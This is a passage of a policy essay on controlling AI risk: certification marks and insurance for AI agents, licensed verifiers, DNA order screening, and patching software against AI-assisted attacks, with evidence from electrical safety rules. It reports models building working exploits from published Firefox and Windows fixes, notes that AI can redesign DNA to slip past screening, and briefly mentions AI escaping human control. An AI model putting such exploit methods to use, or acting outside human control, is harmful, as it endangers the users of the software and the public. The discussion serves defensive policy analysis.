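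An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, and the company that sells the agent chooses which tools and data the audit includes. It does not cover what a customer later does with the agent. If the clinic with four doctors bought a certified booking agent and connected it to medical records, nobody would have tested that connection. AIUC itself wrote to the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate alone does not show that a bank has configured the system safely.

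A change of model is harder to deal with. The company decides which changes need formal review and must run its own tests on those before release. Outside testers might not see the new version until the next quarterly round, so a certified agent could run for almost three months on a model that no outsider has tested in that agent. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is stricter. It lists a new model version, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and new tools among the changes that should prompt a bank to reassess the affected safeguards. But this is a recommendation to banks and does not bind companies that hold the certificate.

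Organisations are certified under ISO/IEC 42001. PECB, which certifies auditors, describes it as a standard for setting up, running and improving an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures for handling AI. An auditor might ask who approves a new model and whether that person approved the last one, but would not test the model's behaviour by attacking it. The certificate therefore stays valid when the model changes, provided the organisation follows its own procedures. According to startiso's *Module 5*, a certificate lasts three years, with an audit in each of the first two years and a fuller one before renewal. Since July 2025, a companion standard from ISO/IEC (2025) has set rules for the bodies that issue these certificates.

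The third mark, UL 3115, covers products that contain AI. It comes from UL Solutions, the company that carries on the electrical laboratory's testing business. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certifications in March, for an energy management system from Qcells and a platform for running smart buildings. The laboratory once overloaded switches to see whether they would fail, but the AI service has so far involved no physical testing. UL Solutions says it relies entirely on documents customers submit about how they built their systems. The mark therefore shows that someone independent has read the maker's account of its safeguards, which is much weaker evidence than an attempt to break them.

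UL's terms, as AI CERTs describes them, also allow for demonstrations and site visits. Certificates last three years, with a visit each year, and UL can suspend one if the product changes. As written, this suspension rule is stricter than AIUC's. But software products change constantly, so how strict the rule is in practice depends largely on which changes a maker has to report.

None of these marks applies to a model on its own, so a clinic that downloads weights gets no certificate with them, even if the developer holds ISO/IEC 42001. The clinic would need to get its own agent certified and pay for outside tests every quarter, which makes little sense for a system that handles 80 emails a day.

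### Insurance policies for AI agents

An insurance policy defines the events that trigger payment, the most the insurer will pay, and the conditions the customer must meet. All three are harder to define for an AI agent than for a building insured against fire.

Whether a policy pays depends partly on who suffers the loss. A liability policy pays when someone else has a claim against the policyholder. If a shop's AI agent refunds too much money, nobody has a claim against the shop, so a liability policy alone would not cover the loss. Other policies cover the policyholder's own losses or pay when a model performs worse than promised. Munich Re has sold cover for the performance of AI models since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London back policies against losses from chatbot errors, as Weil reports.

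Newer policies specifically cover AI agents. AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, covers financial losses caused by hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Established insurers back the policy. In November 2026, Cowbell introduced a separate AI agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) describes it as cover for situations that standard cyber and general liability policies leave out, at a time when more insurers are excluding AI from those policies.

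Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes a problem that limits raise. A person who makes a mistake usually makes it once, but an agent may repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices. Suppose the shop's agent promises 1,000 customers a $200 discount that doesn't exist, and the shop has to honour it. Under the policy, the shop pays the first $1,000 of each loss. If the insurer treats every promise as a separate loss, it pays nothing. If it treats them as one loss with a common cause, it owes $199,000, or as much of that as the limit allows. A shop that compared only premiums and limits could miss this difference.

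Insurance might improve safety through the conditions insurers set for coverage. AIUC ties its insurance to its certificate. Harbor, a start-up that launched in October 2026, lists all the agents a company runs, checks their decisions against the company's rules and blocks those that break them. It says it reassesses an agent whenever the model, tools or data change, and then insures the remaining risk. If it does this reliably, it will catch changes made between quarterly tests.

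Insurers could also start more simply, by requiring customers to follow an existing framework for managing AI risks and giving better-run companies a discount. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes this approach and models it on cyber insurance, where applicants already answer a long questionnaire about their security. A questionnaire costs little, but the insurer learns only what the applicant reports.

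Insurance has an advantage if capable models spread widely, because its conditions bind the company that buys the policy, wherever its model came from. An insurer doesn't need the developer's help to demand a daily limit and a working shut-off from a business that runs a Chinese open-weight model in its own office.

### Proposals to license private verifiers

Some scholars would give private certifiers, usually called independent verification organisations, a legal role. Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether AI developers achieve them. Developers would have to pay for this oversight. Dean Ball has his own version, which the nonprofit Fathom has turned into a model law. Supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than legislators do and can update technical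 standards faster.

As of late July 2026, Weil found the idea at different stages in Congress and the states:

| Place | Proposal or law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | FRONTIER Act: the largest developers must hire licensed verifiers, who report to federal overseers | Introduced in July; revised since, and not law in early December |
| California | SB 813: developers who meet a private body's standards gain protection from lawsuits | Failed |
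| Connecticut | The consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years | Law |
| Virginia | A state commission studies the idea | Study ordered |

Connecticut's certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. This seems a better design than California's, because a company that can still lose in court has a reason to fix dangers the verifier missed, which a company shielded from all lawsuits does not.

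CSIS also wants governments to license verifiers, mainly so that insurers can get reliable information about what they are insuring. That would connect certification with insurance, but only if insurers can trust the verifiers.

### Certifiers paid by those they certify

Under most of these proposals, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Weil expects verifiers to compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient. But it would need experts who could check the verifier's judgments, and the main reason for using private verifiers was that the government had too few such experts.

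AIUC-1 has a similar weakness. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking certification picks its own auditor, and audit firms want repeat business. According to Schellman, AIUC also helps companies fix gaps before it tests them. That is useful to the customer, but it means AIUC is partly testing the results of its own advice.

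AIUC's founders answer that their company would suffer directly from losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. Traditional insurers back AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, according to TBPN Digest, so they may bear much of any loss. If they paid most of a $2 million claim, AIUC's reputation would suffer, but the insurers would lose more money and have a stronger reason to insist on strict tests. The arrangement works best if these insurers check AIUC's findings instead of accepting the certificate.

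Outside institutions may help. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, joined AIUC to offer a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA also governs SOC 2, a widely used audit report on how service companies handle data. Accountants have professional rules on independence that a start-up lacks. But their clients choose and pay them too, and Zeltser thinks auditors who promise fast and easy reports have already damaged trust in SOC 2.

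Defenders of private certification often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has taken manufacturers' fees for more than a century, but Weil attributes its success to incentives that may be weaker for AI. In its early decades, the laboratory answered to fire insurers, who paid for the losses its mistakes caused. Today it works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones the toaster might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. An AI agent may instead harm a company that has never dealt with the agent's developer or user, and customers have much less reason to pay for that company's safety.

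Weil would therefore require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer could hire the same specialists as a licensed verifier, but they would work for a company that loses money if they are wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims. Policies would last a year, and an insurer would reassess a developer that began a major training run or decided to publish a model's weights. Publishing a dangerous model might make a developer's insurance unaffordable, so an American law could have some influence over releases without banning them outright.

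Having money at stake does not make an insurer competent. Before 2008, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities without understanding them and suffered heavy losses, according to the article on the OECD's site. Weil accepts that insurers need more than a stake in the outcome, and would make them publish their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Weil and Trout also disagree about competition. Weil expects it to make prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual that the developers own, like the Factory Mutuals. Competing insurers can be tempted to charge too little for rare losses, since they may collect premiums for years before one occurs. Weil's reasoning fits better for common, moderate losses such as chatbot errors, and Trout's for rare disasters.

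### Companies that don't need a mark

Voluntary certification reaches companies that stand to gain from it. A start-up that sells agents to banks may have to show a certificate before a bank will sign a contract, and can charge enough to pay for the tests. A developer that gives its model weights away may have no customer who requires a certificate. A clinic that runs its own agent has no one to show a certificate to unless its patients or insurer start asking for one.

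The insurance policies now on sale, for hallucinations and leaked data, mostly cover risks where Trout expects insurance to add least. He finds that insurance has much less room to reduce harm from small risks and from accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because the fear of losing customers already encourages care. It could do most about catastrophes that strike outsiders. A company has too little reason to prevent those or insure against them, since it could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Trout concludes that frontier developers will have to be made to buy cover for catastrophes, and he would ban them from meeting the requirement through an insurer that they own and that covers only themselves.

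A government could similarly require some deployers to carry liability insurance. Nearly every American state requires this of car owners, and Weil uses it as a model for AI developers. Deployers would be harder to find than car owners, because cars are registered and have number plates, while there is no register of AI agents. The companies that run payment systems and mailboxes could ask for proof of insurance before they connect an agent, but this would have the same gaps as any other condition they set.

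None of this would restrain someone who downloads a model to commit fraud, because that person will not apply for a certificate and insurers generally refuse to pay for a customer's deliberate crimes. But insurers cover many of the victims. An insurer can require a hospital to fix known software flaws and keep backups before covering it against attacks, and those precautions work whatever model the attacker uses.

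## The case for strengthening what AI can be used to attack

Some researchers doubt that anyone can stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading for long. They would put much more effort into protecting the likely targets of AI-assisted attacks, using precautions such as hospital backups that help whatever model the attacker uses. They want society to be harder to damage and quicker to recover. Most of the work would fall to organisations that don't build AI, such as hospitals, software makers and companies that sell synthetic DNA.

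### From a capability to a harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this approach adaptation. They define it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. They compare it with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

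Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a capability to harm into five steps, and someone can intervene before each one. Their main example is a criminal who tries to steal files from an arms manufacturer by using a model to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient).

| Step | In the example | What could prevent or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write such emails | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
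| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release the model in stages, or only as a hosted service |
| Use | The criminal sends the emails | Avoid: make staff contact details harder to find, and make punishment likely |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets in | Defend: train staff, flag suspicious emails, limit who can open sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state | Remedy: keep some false documents on the server, so that the buyer can't trust the rest |

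The first two interventions are controls on developers, and the other three are adaptation. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the share that succeed, and a remedy reduces the damage from each success. The expected harm is the product of these three quantities, so several mediocre measures can achieve a lot together. If each quantity is halved, the expected harm falls to an eighth. But a model that let criminals send eight times as many convincing emails would cancel that gain. Criminals may also move on to a company with weaker defences, which would shift some of the harm to that company instead of preventing it.

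Remedies for other attacks include backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting an electricity grid, and rerunning an election after proven manipulation. Bernardi and colleagues offer these as examples and make no claim about how well they would work.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting, which requires it to identify new risks, choose and carry out responses, and measure whether they helped. This can be slow. They point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and with AI they may have only months.

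### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can see clearly what a new capability will let attackers do, and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner describes two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay the end, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while. The other is to bring the start forward through better forecasting, such as uplift trials, in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices create known pathogens.

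How people use the buffer matters as much as its length. Toner suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they will soon face, building factories that can quickly scale up vaccine production, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is no expert in either field and means these only as a sketch. Most of her suggestions don't involve AI. Defenders can also use the best hosted models while attackers have to use older ones, but defenders need time to build the better models into the software that people use.

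Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, focus more on the weakness of access controls. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. If there are many separate defences, the rest remain in place when one fails.

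Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls on access to become harsher as models spread. A government that starts with tests before release might later restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and online banking came to rely on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to every upstream control. They regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, and think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare.

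The argument for resilience is a strong reason not to rely on a chokepoint alone, but a weaker reason not to have one at all. When defences are spread across many institutions, an attacker only needs to find one school or hospital that neglected them. The damage from most cyberattacks would stay fairly local, but a contagious disease would spread, so even supporters of resilience look for chokepoints in biology.

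### Screening orders for DNA

An AI model can explain laboratory work, but someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would still need a laboratory, materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to get from text. Obtaining each of these gives other people a chance to notice or refuse. Kapoor and Narayanan would tighten controls on them now, and note that this helps whether or not the danger comes from AI.

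Synthetic DNA has received the most attention. Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make it to a given sequence and ship it. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a list of those linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Vaccine researchers also work with dangerous viruses, so a match doesn't prove bad intent, and someone has to investigate it before the order ships.

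Screening synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States until recently. On 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline set by a presidential order, the White House issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal research money. The nonprofit NTI, which works against nuclear and biological threats, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

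The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These could have become the biological equivalent of a downloaded model, since no supplier sees what the owner makes. New machines will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Model weights can't be locked this way, because their owner can alter them. A machine's lock can presumably be removed too, but that takes work on a physical device.

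Certification depends on testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the Bureau of Standards that wrote the electrical safety code, will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers and screening systems by trying to get orders past them. Until now, suppliers have largely vouched for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

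All of this pressure comes from federal money, so the policy does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further gaps that American biosecurity experts described to *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require them to. Kevin Esvelt of MIT finds some of the wording too vague, but he thinks the policy will make misuse harder and hopes that suppliers will start to screen every customer.

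Two bills in Congress could cover the private market. The sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a stopgap while the government works out a fuller system. The bill would require suppliers to screen orders and customers and to help detect suspicious orders split among several companies. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), fines could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation. Senator Tom Cotton, one of the bill's sponsors, lists several large DNA companies among its supporters. These companies have a commercial reason to support it, since firms that screen now compete with firms that skip the expense.

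American rules may also have some effect abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares them with efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She argues that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep their American customers, even without a treaty. That incentive would be stronger if the law covered every American buyer.

Even universal screening would have to keep improving. It works best when an ordered sequence resembles one already listed as dangerous, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function. Screening therefore has to assess a sequence's function as well as its resemblance to known threats.

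The targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* give a sense of how much remains to be done. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Since some suppliers would still fail, they want to keep would-be attackers unsure which ones, which makes it harder for the public to judge how well screening works. A full list of the suppliers that failed a DNA test would be dangerous because it would help attackers choose where to order, whereas the old fire insurers could publish a list of approved switches without helping anyone start a fire.

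Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but only one tool among many, partly because biologists can alter DNA without ordering it. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) plans for a series of layers, starting with prevention and followed by early detection of an outbreak, attribution (finding out who caused it), response and recovery. Good attribution may discourage an attacker who fears punishment, and fast vaccines make an attack less effective.

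Several of these layers are weak in the United States. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material, but *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) finds that they have no standard procedure for identifying it. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the country's biosecurity system as structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of threat.

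### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

Software attacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. Defenders have to fix the flaws that attackers could use, and each fix involves several people in turn. Mozilla's Firefox browser is a good example of this process.

First, someone finds the flaw. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos Preview, found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic reports that this was more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla's engineers then had to confirm the reports, and they rated 14 of the flaws high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws they fixed in all of 2025. Checking can become a bottleneck, because a model can produce a mistaken report in seconds and ruling it out can take an engineer hours. Mozilla's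 *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a great improvement in the reports to more capable models and better methods of filtering out noise.

Next, developers write a fix, test it and add it to the program's code. Mozilla includes the fix in a new release, which protects users only after they install it.

Mythos Preview greatly sped up the work of finding and fixing bugs. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that a single release fixed 271 bugs the model had found. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. That may be true of existing code,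 but developers keep adding more. Another approach is to remove a whole class of flaws at once. DARPA, the American defence research agency, is paying for tools that translate old programs into a language that prevents most memory errors, a common source of vulnerabilities.

A fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late. But Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a fix as soon as a developer adds it. Security researchers use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers.

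GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, exploited this gap. Ament and colleagues gave the model up to 48 hours for each of the six releases, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox now ships updates every week, so a fix may be public for several days before most users have it. The cost of $1,000 per attack excludes preparation, and the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total. They spent about the same on Google's Chrome and never succeeded, though they warn that a stronger open-weight model might. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in October after the researchers reported it.

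Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model produced 8 complete attacks. Its success rate was only slightly higher on Firefox, whose source code is public, where it produced 8 attacks from 18 fixes.

Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then ship them quickly. This works well for a browser that updates itself, but a hospital may need to check that an update won't disable its scanners, and some industrial equipment gets no updates at all. The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI now makes it possible to find and fix flaws across the industry in the time that remains, and that installing the fixes is the hard part.

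Some precautions help even when an organisation has unfixed flaws and doesn't know which one an attacker will use. It can require a second proof of identity at login, divide its network so that an intruder on one machine can't easily reach the others, and keep backups offline.

### Whether there is time

Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before a broadly comparable model was available for download. They found thousands of flaws in that time, but finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in a month because it has a paid security team. Volunteers maintain much of the other software the world depends on, and they may not keep up with so many reports.

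By the time the buffer ended, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. In a test that Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The next buffer may not last any longer. If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, people will probably be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best public ones around the middle of 2027.

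Blanco also cites Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Lambert takes this as evidence against banning open models. But a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which tools an intruder used.

Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in history. For years, free programs have been able to test software for flaws at a scale no human could match, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders could examine their own systems more closely. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the change to be painless, and recall that teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline in the internet's early years. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which are poorly defended today. An office with no security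 staff gets little benefit from having better access to its own systems unless someone else does the security work.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the coming months of work on cyber threats as crucial preparation for later generations of models. It acknowledges that it is hard to prepare for incidents nobody has yet imagined.

Toner accepts that her strategy could fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about how society would cope. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to adapt because people would already have the weights. Her argument is also limited to misuse by people. She has much less confidence in adaptation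 if AI systems escape human control, because humanity has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than itself. She supports controls on frontier AI to address that danger.

### Who pays for resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts contributed to, finds little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI. Many of these measures are at an early stage, and nobody has evaluated them systematically. Most of the report's examples, such as quarantine and offline backups, were developed for older risks. They are probably still useful, but nobody knows how well they would work against many more attacks at once.

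Measures to protect one system can also fail because of a weakness in another that it depends on. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. A hospital with excellent computer security could come to a halt if an attack closed the laboratory that tests its blood samples. Defensive research also carries a risk, because attackers can use the same tools that defenders use to find flaws.

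Spending on resilience is small next to spending on AI. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. Private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but only part of that is for resilience.

The shortfall exists partly because the benefits of better defences go to so many people. A power company that improves its security also protects the shops and hospitals on its grid, but it pays the whole bill. AI developers pay for only some of the harm their models might do. Governments could correct this with tax credits, purchasing rules or promises to buy new vaccines in advance, or by making companies liable for more of the harm.

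Kapoor and Narayanan see the lack of public investment as a political failure, not an argument against resilience. Resilience needs legislators to approve funding, agencies to cooperate and many local bodies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the American government has become bad at all of this. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier, because the executive branch can act alone and the burden falls on the firms that created the risk. The two argue that politicians who don't invest now may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

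They are right that governments could choose differently. But those governments would have to improve within months to use the present buffer, and the first signs from the DNA policy are mixed. NIST has less than a year to write the screening standards and set up the tests, and its duties under the policy depend on available funding. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who welcomes the policy as real progress, told *Science* it was uncertain whether the money would come.

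## Whether the electrical controls worked, and why

People who favour controls near the point of use often treat electrical safety as a proven success, usually citing a fall in the number of fires. Crawford and Goh, for example, note that fires affected just over 350,000 American homes in 2023, 54% fewer than in 1980. They credit much of this improvement to building codes, materials and safety standards that grew out of the insurers' early work.

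The fall is real, and the risk to each home fell further because the country now has many more homes. But the total includes every kind of home fire, such as those started by cigarettes or hot cooking oil. Americans smoke much less than they did in 1980, and most homes have since acquired smoke alarms, which help people put out fires before they spread. The national electrical code was also already 83 years old in 1980, so both periods had a code, and comparing them can't show what would have happened without one.

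A more convincing test would compare homes or places that a rule covered with similar ones that it didn't. Few such comparisons exist for electricity, and most are weak.

### Devices that prevent shocks

The strongest evidence concerns a device, the ground-fault circuit interrupter (GFCI), rather than a rule. A fuse protects wires from overheating, but a current far too small to melt it can stop a person's heart. A GFCI, called a residual current device (RCD) in Britain, compares the current flowing out to an appliance with the current coming back. If a few thousandths of an ampere are missing, the missing current may be passing through someone's body to the earth, so the device cuts off the circuit in a fraction of a second.

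The American electrical code first required ground-fault circuit interrupters (GFCIs) near swimming pools and for outdoor sockets, and added bathrooms in 1975. *Ground Fault Circuit Interrupters*, from the Electrical Safety Foundation International (ESFI), reports that accidents with consumer products electrocuted an average of 491 Americans a year between 1971 and 1980. By 2001 the number had fallen to 180. In *Ground-Fault Circuit-Interrupters (GFCIs)* (2008), the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gives GFCIs a significant share of the credit for the decline.

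Ault's *1995 National Estimates of Electrocutions Associated with Consumer Products* reports that electrocutions involving consumer products fell from 340 in 1985 to 230 in 1995, or 32%, while all other electrocutions, which include many accidents at work, fell from 470 to 330, or 30%. If GFCIs in homes were the main cause, deaths involving consumer products should have fallen noticeably faster than the rest. Better emergency medicine might have reduced both, or separate improvements at home and at work might have had similar effects by coincidence.

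Evidence about the device itself is more persuasive. *Economic Considerations* (Karels 2003) cites a 1982 analysis in which the testing laboratory UL found GFCIs to be 81% to 95% effective at preventing electrocution deaths. Karels, an economist at CPSC, used this range to estimate how many deaths builders could prevent by protecting about ten more circuits in every home. Consumer products were involved in 196 electrocution deaths a year in the late 1990s. In about 53% of these cases, a GFCI would not have helped or newer building rules had already dealt with the danger. GFCIs might prevent 75 to 88 of the remaining 92 deaths a year.

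The extra cost was about $50 per home, and Karels put the benefit at $86 to $100 if the devices lasted 40 years. If future benefits were given less weight, the benefit nearly equaled the cost. These estimates were calculated from the UL figure, and nobody had yet observed the lives saved.

The calculation also assumes that the devices keep working. *Analysis of GFCI Data* (Greene, 2004) describes a survey in which home inspectors in several cities tested installed GFCIs, and UL examined some of those that had failed. The failures worried CPSC staff enough that they asked for a more reliable design. A socket with a failed GFCI can still supply power, so its owner may never learn that the protection is gone.

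### Britain's rules for home wiring

On 1 January 2005, England and Wales extended their building regulations to electrical work in homes through a measure called Part P. Anyone planning a riskier job, such as adding a circuit, had to notify the local authority or a private inspector and pay for an inspection, which cost an average of £246 by 2012. Electricians who joined an approved scheme could certify their own work instead, and the scheme inspected samples of it.

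The government's own evaluation, the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Building Regulations Part P, Electrical Safety in Dwellings* (2012), compares deaths from electric shocks at home with those elsewhere. Deaths at home fell from 68 in 2001 to 2005 to 41 in 2006 to 2010, while deaths elsewhere, which Part P did not cover, stayed the same. The numbers are small, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop.

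But the share of homes with RCDs also rose, from 40% in 2001 to 62% in 2009. Electricians probably installed some of these to follow the new rules, while others would have gone in anyway as owners replaced old wiring. The department could not separate the effect of Part P from the long decline in deaths, even with the longest run of figures available. Its consultants then assumed that Part P was responsible for half the reduction, or about 2.5 lives saved a year in England.

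The evidence on fires is weaker. Fires linked to fixed wiring generally increased until comparable records ended in 2007, although they fell in that final year. An earlier review of fire reports had suggested that rules of this kind could prevent 30% of fires in mains wiring, so the department assumed that Part P did. It assumed 15% for other electrical fires caused by faulty equipment.

On these assumptions, ten years of Part P would cost £350 million and bring £425 million in benefits. If the true benefits were a fifth smaller, the costs would exceed them. More than half of the first year's benefits came from injuries that Part P was thought to have prevented, and that estimate also relied on assumptions made before the rules began.

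The department argued that it was too early to judge, because work done in 2005 may take years to deteriorate and only some homes have any electrical work in a given year. Similarly, Britain began requiring gas installers to register in 1989, and deaths from carbon monoxide had not clearly fallen after five years, but had after ten.

Part P had a clearer effect on electricians. About 13,000 firms belonged to the main voluntary bodies before it began, and nearly 40,000 had registered by 2012. Sales of test instruments marketed for Part P work rose by 35% in 2004 and 55% in 2005. In a survey of almost 4,000 registered installers, 53% thought the standard of work had improved and 39% saw no change. But they had paid to join the system, so they had some reason to think well of it.

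The House of Commons Communities and Local Government Committee's *Building Regulations certification of domestic electrical work* (2014) concluded that Part P had raised standards but that enforcement was patchy. Only 14% of the public had heard of Part P, compared with 45% for the gas register. A registered firm needed a qualified supervisor to check its work, but the person who came to the house did not have to be a qualified electrician. Many customers probably assumed that person was qualified.

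### Licences for electricians

Most American states go further than Part P and forbid unlicensed people to do electrical work for pay. The best-known evidence suggests that this can backfire. According to Stokes's *Electrician Licensing In Missouri*, Carroll and Gaston's *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981) found more electrocutions in places with stricter licensing. Stokes's explanation is that licensing makes electricians more expensive, so more people do the work themselves and have accidents. Empower Mississippi's *Does occupational licensing protect the public?* links the deaths to places where licensing had reduced the number of journeyman electricians, who are qualified to work but not to run a business. Plumbing showed a similar pattern, with higher sales of plumbing supplies per house where there were fewer plumbers.

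Stokes and Empower Mississippi both argue for lighter licensing, and a difference between places can have other causes. A sparsely populated state, for example, may have few electricians and also many farm workers who use tall machinery near power lines. But amateur electrical work is certainly dangerous, and if higher prices push many people into doing it, some of them will die. The Department for Communities and Local Government cites British records from the early 1990s on deaths involving wiring or appliances. Where the victim's activity was known, a third of these deaths happened during do-it-yourself electrical work and another quarter during other maintenance or home improvement.

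American states have changed their licensing rules at different times, which allows a fairer comparison that removes permanent differences between states. Seven states introduced statewide licences between 2000 and 2007, and several others added requirements such as exams. After accounting for nationwide trends, stricter licensing between 1992 and 2007 had no clear effect on how many electricians died at work or how long injured ones stayed at home. Reported injuries were somewhat higher under stricter rules, perhaps because licensed firms kept better records. Electricians' wages were 6% to 8% higher where states set requirements such as exams or a minimum level of education.

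These results concern harm to electricians, but licensing is mainly supposed to protect the people who live with their work, so licensed electricians may still wire safer houses. A broader review for the Federal Trade Commission by Cox and Foster found that well-designed licensing can raise service quality, but that many restrictions raised prices without appearing to improve quality. For electrical work, there is better evidence that licences raise pay than that they prevent deaths.

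### Certified breakers that did not trip

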